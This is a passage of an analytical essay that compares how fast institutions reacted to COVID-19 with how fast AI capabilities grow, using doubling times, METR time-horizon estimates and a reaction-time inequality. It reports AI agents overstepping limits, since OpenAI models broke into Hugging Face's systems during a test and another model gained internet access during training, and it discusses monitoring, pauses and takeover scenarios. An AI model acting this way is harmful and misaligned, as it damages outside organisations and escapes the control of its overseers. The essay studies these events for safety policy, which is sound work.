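The table converts the ten weeks of early 2020 in two ways. The middle column assumes that institutions need ten weeks, whatever they face. The last column assumes that they need 23 doublings of the threat, which is how many fit into ten weeks if each takes three days.

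| Doubling time | Doublings in ten weeks | Time needed for 23 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days (COVID-19 in Europe) | 23 | 10 weeks |
| 89 days (AI time horizon since 2024) | 0.8 | 5.6 years |
| 4 months (AI time horizon, common estimate) | 0.6 | 7.7 years |
| 7 months (AI time horizon since 2019) | 0.3 | 13.4 years |

If institutions need a fixed amount of calendar time to react, Shah's optimism looks justified. The time horizon would grow by only 50 to 70 per cent while governments decided what to do. Even a government as slow as Britain's, which took 83 days from the first reports to lock down, would act before the horizon doubled.

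If institutions always need the same 23 doublings to react, they would take nearly eight years at the four-month rate. By then, starting from o3's 110 minutes, AI would be able to do tasks that would take one person about 7,700 working years. Any serious danger from AI would surely arrive long before that, so the reaction would come too late.

The choice of start date matters here as much as it did for Britain. The shortest tasks in METR's original set took a person one second, according to *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025). Starting from a one-second horizon, 23 doublings give a horizon of about 2,300 hours, or a little more than one working year. An institution that took the earliest language models as its warning could therefore take 23 doublings to react and conceivably still be in time.

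The count of 23 doublings is partly hypothetical, since the virus had hardly reached Europe on 31 December. The seven doublings between the British modellers' assessment and the lockdown are a fairer measure. At four months per doubling, those seven would take 28 months.

### Delays that depend on growth

Neither extreme describes a real institution, because a reaction is made up of different kinds of delay. Some take roughly the same time whatever the threat. Officials have to draft a rule, legislators have to vote on it, and somebody has to build the laboratories or train the inspectors. Others last until people have seen enough change to be convinced, so they grow longer when the threat grows slowly. A simple way to combine them is

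reaction time = F + k × T

where F is the fixed time, T is the doubling time of the threat, and k is the number of doublings that decision makers have to see before they act. If k is zero, the reaction takes the same number of days against every threat. If F is zero, it takes the same number of doublings.

The fixed part was a serious handicap against COVID-19 and would be a much smaller one against AI progressing at its recent pace. The wait of four to six months for protective equipment in early 2020 equals 40 to 60 doublings of an epidemic that doubles every three days, but only 1 to 1.5 doublings of an AI time horizon that doubles every four months. AI could also help with some of this work. Krakovna suggested that, in a slow takeoff, powerful but not fully general AI might be used to improve institutions, though she was unsure how well this would work.

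However, some fixed delays would be longer for AI. Britain made its lockdown legally binding within three days because it could use an existing law. A government that wanted to restrict the training of AI models might first have to pass a new law, create a regulator and negotiate with other governments. These steps could easily take more than a year.

The persuasion part is harder to estimate. In March 2020 European governments seem to have reacted more to their neighbours, probably Italy above all, than to deaths at home. This makes k smaller for most countries than we would estimate from their own cases, since one disaster abroad can persuade many governments at once.

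A gradual threat may raise k. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* compares slow and fast takeoffs with past technological risks. The first nuclear test and the start of CERN's particle collider were clear thresholds, and people could ask beforehand whether it was safe to cross them. When capabilities grow slowly, researchers may take each small step without carefully evaluating the risk. This guess rests on very few examples, and nobody halted either project. Still, the lack of a clear threshold is a real drawback of gradual change. A longer doubling time gives institutions more days, but without a clear threshold they may use up more doublings.

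The arithmetic requires only that F and k both be well above zero, as they probably are. It doesn't depend on how governments would be persuaded or by what sort of event. A faster takeoff shortens the persuasion delay in days but not the fixed delay, so the fixed delay spans more doublings. A law that takes a year spans three doublings if the doubling time is four months, and six if it is two months.

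### How fast AI is growing now

A two-month rate is plausible. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on its own index of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its research.

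Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3. The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The figure measures an index of test scores, not the time horizon, so the horizon's doubling time hasn't necessarily halved.

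Figures from ordinary work are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that work by themselves, succeed at real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they could complete at a modest 23 per cent success rate more than doubled in seven months.

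Growth looks much slower when agents must succeed more often. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The two findings are compatible because an agent can get much better at long tasks it usually fails, and keep failing at some kinds of short ones. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve its models. The 80 per cent threshold is more useful to a minister who wants to know when AI could replace a careful employee, and a lower threshold to one who worries about an attacker who can try many times.

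### Capability and danger

When COVID-19 infections double, deaths eventually double too, but harm from AI has no such fixed ratio to a model's time horizon. A model with twice the time horizon may do no more damage than its predecessor if its developers have trained it well and limited its access to computers and money, or far more if the extra capability lets it get past those limits. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) acknowledges that it is unclear how its measure corresponds even to real-world impact, let alone danger.

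The time horizon also covers a narrow range of work. METR built it from software and research tasks, and AI ability varies greatly between types of task. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on their successes. METR's update of November 2026 added tasks that require judgement. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. If the worst dangers require good judgement over long periods, the time horizon may make them seem closer than they are.

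Doublings of the horizon are not equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and allowed difficulty to rise unevenly with the time a person needs. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Epidemiologists don't have this problem, because they count infections and each one adds the same amount to the total.

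AI capabilities are hardest to measure in the most advanced models, where measurement matters most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, METR can't use them to measure how much further its ability extends, and has to pay skilled people to attempt much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on the problem, describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

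The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month doubling time. British advisers in March 2020 had the epidemic's growth rate wrong by a factor of about two. People watching AI have a better estimate of the past growth rate, but it won't help them much if growth has recently sped up.

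### The time left before irreversible harm

The comparison that carries over best is between the reaction time and the time left before the harm becomes irreversible. It gives days and doublings each their proper place. Suppose that, when a warning arrives, D doublings remain before the point of no return. The time left is D × T, and institutions act in time if

F + k × T < D × T

which is the same as F < (D − k) × T. In words, the fixed delays have to fit into the time that remains after people have been convinced.

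If a law takes one year to pass and enforce, governments have to be convinced more than three doublings before the point of no return if the horizon doubles every four months, and more than six if it doubles every two months. Suppose, for illustration, that the point of no return comes when AI systems can do a year of human work, or 2,000 hours. Governments would then have to decide when AI could do tasks of about six weeks at the slower rate, or about four working days at the faster rate, when many people would find the danger hard to believe in.

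The inequality also shows where Krakovna and Shah disagree. Shah relies on T, because when each doubling takes months, even a few remaining doublings give a slow legislature time to act. Krakovna worries that k may be as large as D. If most people accept the danger only when general AI arrives, D − k is zero and a longer doubling time doesn't help. Her conclusion that a slow takeoff might not be much safer follows if she's right about consensus.

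Another advantage of this standard over the measures used for 2020 is that the verdict doesn't depend on when the count starts. Starting earlier adds the same number of days to the reaction time and to the time left. Britain's reaction can be counted as taking 83 days or 3, but the verdict depends only on whether Britain acted before the harm it wanted to avoid became unavoidable.

Whether a response came in time depends on which harm it is judged against. According to the inquiry, Britain had lost the chance to contain its outbreak by 12 March, so the lockdown came at least 11 days too late for that. The response did come in time to keep London's intensive care units from running out of beds. There was no single deadline for preventing deaths, because each day of delay led to more of them. The chance to eradicate the virus worldwide had probably passed before most governments took any serious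 action.

*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a retrospective post on the pandemic, argues that COVID-19 soon became impossible to eradicate, and that general AI, once built, would not go away even if it killed millions of people. The comparison fits a model that anyone can download and copy, because nobody can recall every copy. It is weaker for a model that runs only in a few data centres, because its owners can still switch it off. Decisions to deploy or release a model may therefore set the deadline for acting, and governments have more control over those decisions than over a virus.

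The post also advises readers to expect the median outcome of a crisis. A commenter asked what would follow if humanity dies in the median outcome too. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes comfort from 2020, when most countries came through with a middling performance because lockdowns could reverse much of the mistake of acting late. If an AI harm is irreversible, a government that acts a month late may be unable to correct its mistake.

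Lesser AI harms, such as fraud or the hacking of a company, accumulate during a delay, but people can repair much of the damage. For these, it makes sense to ask how much harm another month would add, so the formula for growth during a delay is a better guide than the deadline. The deadline matters for a loss of human control, a takeover, or a release that nobody can undo.

Acting once before the deadline may not be enough. One participant in the 2020 discussion argued that a slow takeoff could be more dangerous than a fast one, because a careful developer's head start over careless ones would matter less. Institutions would then have to keep preventing or shutting down unsafe systems until safe ones got ahead, since a restriction on AI, like a lockdown, would protect people only while it lasted.

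The most obvious difficulty is that nobody knows the deadline. Even the British advisers, who could count London's hospital beds, calculated their deadline from the wrong doubling time. Estimates for AI differ far more. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. The article calls his estimate an outlier and reports that even the people most worried about such risks mostly expect them in a few years. Naam thinks forecasts of imminent superintelligence rest on misleading charts.

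The deadline may also move closer while institutions deliberate. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that if each model helps to build the next one sooner, there is less time to check that each one is safe. T then shrinks, so multiplying the remaining doublings by today's doubling time overstates the time left.

One way to cope is to decide on the response in advance. Anthropic has said it will have taken specific steps to secure its AI and monitor its development by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. A threshold like this lowers k, because nobody has to be persuaded again when it is reached, and preparation lowers F. But the threshold works only if somebody can tell when the company has crossed it. In August, Anthropic did not believe it had. METR estimated that the pace in October was about twice the earlier pace, with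 a range of 1.3 to 3 times, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

The standard still works when the deadline is uncertain, but the reaction time has to be compared with a range of dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the point of no return is more than six years away, and a one in ten chance that it is less than 18 months away. A government that needs 18 months to react would have years to spare if the six-year estimate were right. But it would still have a one in ten chance of being too late, which is very high for an irreversible harm. The speed institutions need therefore depends mostly on the earliest plausible dates.

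In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi considers it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027, and concludes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that. He thinks a plan is also bad if it fails when events take longer. Many governments had both problems in 2020, when they reacted late to the first wave and then had no strategy for the months after it.

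## Whether AI would set off a comparable reaction

Shah thought AI would probably not bring a single crisis that made institutions act faster. In 2026 it brought several small crises, which did make the companies involved act faster. Whether a larger one would move governments as the pandemic did depends on what made them act in March 2020, and on how far the same factors would be present in an AI crisis.

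### What made people act in 2020

By mid-March 2020, people in Europe had seen reports of deaths in Italian hospitals. They could follow daily counts and easily imagine catching the virus themselves. They had also watched China and then Italy impose lockdowns, which any government could order. Almost none of this was true in January.

An AI system could kill people, but the incidents that alarmed the industry in 2026 were mostly break-ins to other organisations' computers, which are harder to picture than a full hospital. A commenter on Martin's post, *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, listed conditions for a strong reaction, including an intuitive understanding of the danger and a historical memory of it. Martin suggested that disease triggers old instincts about purity and disgust. People may have no such instincts about nuclear war or AI.

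The history of nuclear close calls is partly reassuring. Martin quotes an interview with Anders Sandberg, who studies existential risks, about the many times nuclear war nearly began. Sandberg's findings suggest that people tended to stop at the last moment. If we knew only of narrow escapes because nobody survives the alternative, survivors should remember few close calls from the years with the most warheads, when a war was most likely to kill everyone. Sandberg found roughly the opposite. But the people who held back knew what a launch would do, whereas an engineer who starts a training run may not know what the model will be capable of.

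The loop that held R near 1 depended on daily counts that rose when people were careless and fell when they were careful, because people can only adjust their caution to a danger they can follow. AI has no similar count. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents by late October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but that is a running total from the company responsible. COVID-19 patients turned up at hospitals whether or not anyone had tested for the virus, whereas the victim of an AI break-in may never notice it, or may not know whose system was behind it.

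Personal danger is probably the hardest trigger to replace. The commenter who pointed out that isolation protected the people who isolated concluded that nobody can count on the Morituri Nolumus Mori effect for risks with a different structure. The test for preparing in February 2020 weighed the probability of harm times its size against the cost, p × B > C. For someone acting alone it becomes

s × p × B > C

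where s is the share of the danger that the precaution removes, and B now counts only the harm to the person or company deciding. For someone who could stay at home in March 2020, s was fairly close to 1. If six AI companies are equally dangerous, s is at most one sixth for any of them, and lower still if the others take over the work that one gives up. A citizen who stops using AI removes almost none of the danger.

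In an interview that Martin quotes, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued that the United States should be willing to pay many trillions of dollars to lower the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, even if it cared only about its own 300 million people. That reduction would save an expected 3 million American lives, which are worth $30 trillion at $10 million per life, roughly the figure that American agencies use. The government of a large country therefore has a strong selfish motive to act, but its ministers have to work that out from an argument, whereas in March 2020 they could simply be afraid of catching the virus.

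Free riding has not stopped every precaution. In October 2026 OpenAI said it would train its most advanced models without internet access. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier doubted that the safety gains would justify the burden for a company that did this alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). But Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Both companies had a private motive, since a company whose models break into other firms' systems faces lawsuits and lost customers. They would have less reason to guard against a disaster that would hit everyone equally.

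Lockdowns were crude but easy to understand, because people who don't meet can't infect one another. The closest equivalent for AI is to stop training or using a model. That works at once for that model, but nobody agrees on what would make it safe to start again. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as basing its decision to block access on "the current state of alignment research" as well as on monitoring and internet security. In other words, OpenAI kept the models off the internet because it could not yet rely on them to behave.

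### A sudden change of mood

The commenter who listed conditions for a strong reaction also included a sudden rise in danger, which a gradual takeoff may never supply.

Martin thought institutions might become alarmed anyway. He imagined a takeoff lasting a couple of years in which warning signs increase slightly every day, most people ignore a small group of safety researchers, and people learn little from smaller disasters, just as they had learned little from SARS and MERS. Then attitudes change for no obvious reason, and governments ban or restrict AI development, either just before the crisis or just too late.

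The change need not come from new information. Martin describes February 2020 as a case of pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately doubt something but go along with it because everyone else seems to accept it. Even experts who raised the alarm did so quietly, apparently to avoid causing panic. When people are waiting for one another, a minor event can change many minds at once. The neighbour effect that Sebhatu and colleagues measured suggests governments behave somewhat similarly.

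By late 2026 AI experts were speaking out. Business Standard credits the year's incidents and stark warnings from within the industry with bringing the safety debate into the mainstream. That should make a sudden shift more likely than it was in 2020, but people also have to believe the warnings. Martin expected countries with high social trust to react better, because their citizens can agree on how dangerous things are. He gave Japan, Denmark and Sweden as examples of countries that had done better than their governments' measures would suggest.

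Kulveit and technicalities (2022), in *Hinges and crises*, gave four conditions under which lessons from COVID-19 carry over to another risk. The crisis must unfold over weeks or years, governments must have some role in it, the risk must be at least partly visible, and the general public must be involved in some way. A gradual AI takeoff could meet all four conditions, but an AI that escapes and becomes vastly more powerful within hours would meet hardly any.

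A commenter on their post thought the second kind of crisis was more likely. In his account, a researcher has an idea and writes some code, and a number on a screen goes up. The world looks the same until the AI has already won. Jan Kulveit replied that the biggest advances usually come from large teams with expensive computers, who know that they are doing something important. He listed other routes, including companies gradually handing their decisions to machines, AI persuasion destabilising politics, and an AI system built for cybersecurity causing a major disaster to which the world reacts. The incidents of 2026 resembled a mild version of the last route, which is some evidence that AI can give visible warnings before the worst happens, but not evidence of how governments will use them.

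### What happened to gain-of-function research

Governments' behaviour after the pandemic is more discouraging than their behaviour during it. Gain-of-function research can make a pathogen more infectious or deadly, and an accident could start another pandemic. In early 2021, one AI risk researcher advised colleagues to press governments for better policy on biological risks, as practice for AI. By autumn 2022, in the researcher's view, those colleagues had achieved almost nothing.

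The researcher concluded that a warning shot, a limited disaster or near miss that reveals a larger danger, probably wouldn't change much for AI. COVID-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Gain-of-function laboratories often depend on public money, and few people had a stake in their research. If governments could not stop this research after the pandemic, they were unlikely to restrain AI, where companies expect enormous profits and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

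The researcher considered two reasons for more optimism. AI may need only a little help from governments, so their incompetence would matter less. Or advice may count only when senior people give it, and today's young advisers will be senior by the time their advice is needed. The researcher had some sympathy for the second idea but thought anyone relying on it had to explain why sensible advice would be so much more effective in 2041 than it was in 2021.

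Forum commenters disputed both the evidence and the conclusion. One asked what advocates had tried. Another said $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had dropped out of President Biden's main spending bill, and blamed a lack of public pressure. Others pointed out that smaller sums seemed to have survived, and a British participant had found influencing policy easy and worthwhile. "Approximately nothing" was therefore too harsh, though a few funding successes fall short of a ban.

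One critic replied more generally that governments have acted strongly on other threats. They transformed airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and before 2000 they paid to fix the Y2K fault in computers. The United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, and it tracks asteroids that might hit the Earth. The critic thought governments react when a danger could affect decision makers personally, when it has a definite date, and when ready options and influential advisers exist. AI risk has no definite date, unlike Y2K.

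A defender of the pessimistic view answered that AI is harder than all of these. The defender would be reassured only if advocates had made some government perform better than any government ever had, and thought biosecurity had been their best chance to show they could. Someone else compared AI with nuclear weapons, which a few powerful states kept fairly scarce. The narrow supply chain for advanced chips might allow similar control over AI. But AI earns its owners money, unlike nuclear bombs, so states have more reason to let it spread.

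Another weakness in the comparison favours the optimists, because an AI disaster would leave less doubt about which technology was responsible. Scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, so governments could treat gain-of-function research as a separate matter. The premise that governments did not act against this research is also out of date. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and to suspend it at home until a stricter policy was ready. The order came five years after the lockdowns, which suggests that governments can still act on a warning once the emergency is over, but only at their ordinary pace.

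Another dispute is whether the pandemic predicts public opposition to AI. One participant in a debate about AI risk saw COVID-19 as evidence of wariness towards new technology as well as of government failure. The participant argued that strong forces already hold back nuclear power, vaccines, genetic engineering and geoengineering, and might hold back AI too. A critic called this an attempt to describe a massive failure flatteringly, since a society so wary of technology would not have gain-of-function research. The participant replied that opponents had once got that research banned, though the ban didn't last, and that they would have made the issue a priority if they were even roughly rational.

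People who oppose vaccines and nuclear power as well as dangerous experiments are not choosing what to oppose by how risky it is. This evidence makes serious opposition to AI seem quite likely, but it may target useful products and miss the training runs that worry researchers most.

One person replied to the original argument that even if a warning shot did not change policy, it might lead the top AI companies to slow down voluntarily, perhaps giving safety researchers a couple more years. Someone else mentioned a prediction market that gave only a 7 per cent chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. After the summer of 2026, the suggestion looks good and the forecast looks too low.

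### How quickly companies reacted in 2026

On 11 July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own models were responsible, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI (2026) said so publicly the next day.

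OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that immediately after the incident the company paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. The post, dated 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time.

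As with Britain in March 2020, the reaction time depends on the dates chosen. OpenAI announced the training pause on 18 August, 38 days after the attack and 29 days after it understood what had happened. It described the two-week pause in the past tense. If the pause was over by 18 August, it had begun by 4 August, at most 15 days after OpenAI understood what had happened. Counting only to the first restrictions, the reaction took a few days at most.

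Detection took nine days, a large part of the total. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the models had apparently been online for several days before anyone stopped them. Britain also had trouble noticing a problem at home, although a company should find it easier to monitor its own computers than a government does to detect a new virus.

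The next reaction was faster. On 20 September another OpenAI model gained internet access during training, and by 25 September the company had announced a pause in training its most capable models. Practice seems to have helped, as it helped governments respond to Omicron. Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted 11 days at most. OpenAI did not disclose that training had resumed until 23 October.

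Test results, as well as harm, triggered a reaction. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. It imposed stricter security controls on Astra because internal tests had come close enough to a threshold written in advance. Britain's plans in February 2020 had no such threshold. Ministers had the modellers' forecasts by early March, but no agreed level at which they had to act.

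OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An hour is much faster than anything governments did in 2020. Staff can act this quickly because they don't have to persuade anyone first, though how well the rule works depends on them following it when a pause is expensive.

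These pauses are weak evidence about how institutions would handle a large danger. OpenAI called the July attack unprecedented, but its effects were far smaller than an epidemic's. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and its monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. These are substantial burdens for a company, but far smaller than those of closing a country's schools and shops. A company can also end its own pause whenever it likes, and outsiders have little way to check what it did. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

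Later statements suggest that the caution lasted beyond the first alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) said the company was still pacing its development and holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases. Four months of caution is longer than many governments managed in 2020, but OpenAI was judging its own progress.

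### From the accord to binding law

The American government's main response came on 29 September, when President Trump and leading AI companies signed a safety accord. That was exactly ten weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. The match with the spring of 2020 is a coincidence, and the attack was only one of several things that may have prompted the accord.

The accord's content was also much milder than the lockdown, and closer to the advice of 16 March. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with outside auditors and create independent committees to oversee the teams doing the checks. Trump called the accord morally binding and praised self-regulation, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president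 stressed that the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump signed an executive order the same day, but the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence".

On 3 December, US administration officials met the companies that had signed the AI accord and agreed on an end-of-year deadline for hiring an external auditor and forming an internal safety team, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will aim to have their board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

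| Start of the count | End of the count | Days | Doublings of the AI time horizon at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July: attack on Hugging Face | 20 July: OpenAI realises its models did it | 9 | 0.1 |
| 11 July: attack on Hugging Face | 18 August: OpenAI announces the training pause | 38 | 0.3 |
| 20 September: second incident | By 25 September: OpenAI announces another pause | at most 5 | less than 0.1 |
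| 21 July: OpenAI admits responsibility | 29 September: White House accord | 70 | 0.6 |
| 21 July: OpenAI admits responsibility | 31 January 2027: target for board committees to meet | 194 | 1.6 |

All of these are short compared with recent AI progress. But the table covers only voluntary steps, which a company or an administration can take without a vote. According to iDNES.cz, Trump does not fear that AI could escape human control and says its development can't be stopped. He could sign an accord without accepting the danger, much as Johnson could call the UK well prepared in early March 2020, but a binding limit would need much more conviction.

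Binding law has moved far more slowly. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began in August 2026, more than five years later. Over that period the AI time horizon would double about 9 times, a 512-fold increase, at the older seven-month rate, and about 16 times at the four-month rate. The proposal came 19 months before ChatGPT and had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them later.

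The AI Act was slow compared with AI progress, but five years is quite normal for a major law. American campaigners often expect to spend six to ten years on significant legislation. An eight-year, $100 million campaign helped win the right to negotiate drug prices for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Legislators also didn't write the AI Act in an emergency, so its timetable is weak evidence of how fast the EU would move in one.

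Laws passed slowly can still speed up a later crisis response. Kulveit and technicalities argue that crises make new policies possible, as the pandemic did with stay-at-home orders and unconditional payments to much of the population. Who benefits depends partly on whether someone already has a proposal prepared and experts ready to advise. Another commenter on Martin's post similarly said that leaders in a crisis adopt whatever respectable ideas are available. Existing law also sped up Britain's lockdown. European regulators now have some powers over general-purpose AI models, so they would not have to start from nothing.

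Speed would not be enough if the restrictions soon stopped working. One commenter on Martin's post worried that a late ban on AI development would come when superintelligent AI was only a factor of 10 or 100 in computing power away. Better algorithms can close that gap without any new computers. If they make the available computing power go a times as far each year, a gap of G lasts

t = ln G / ln a

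years. With a threefold improvement each year, a factor of 10 lasts about 2.1 years and a factor of 100 about 4.2. The commenter also expected very persuasive AI systems to weaken whatever laws governments passed, and thought a late reaction might even do harm. Progress could slow under a ban, since fewer people would work on algorithms and they would have less computing power for experiments. But a government that froze only the hardware would have to follow it with something better within a few years, and the AI Act alone took more than five.
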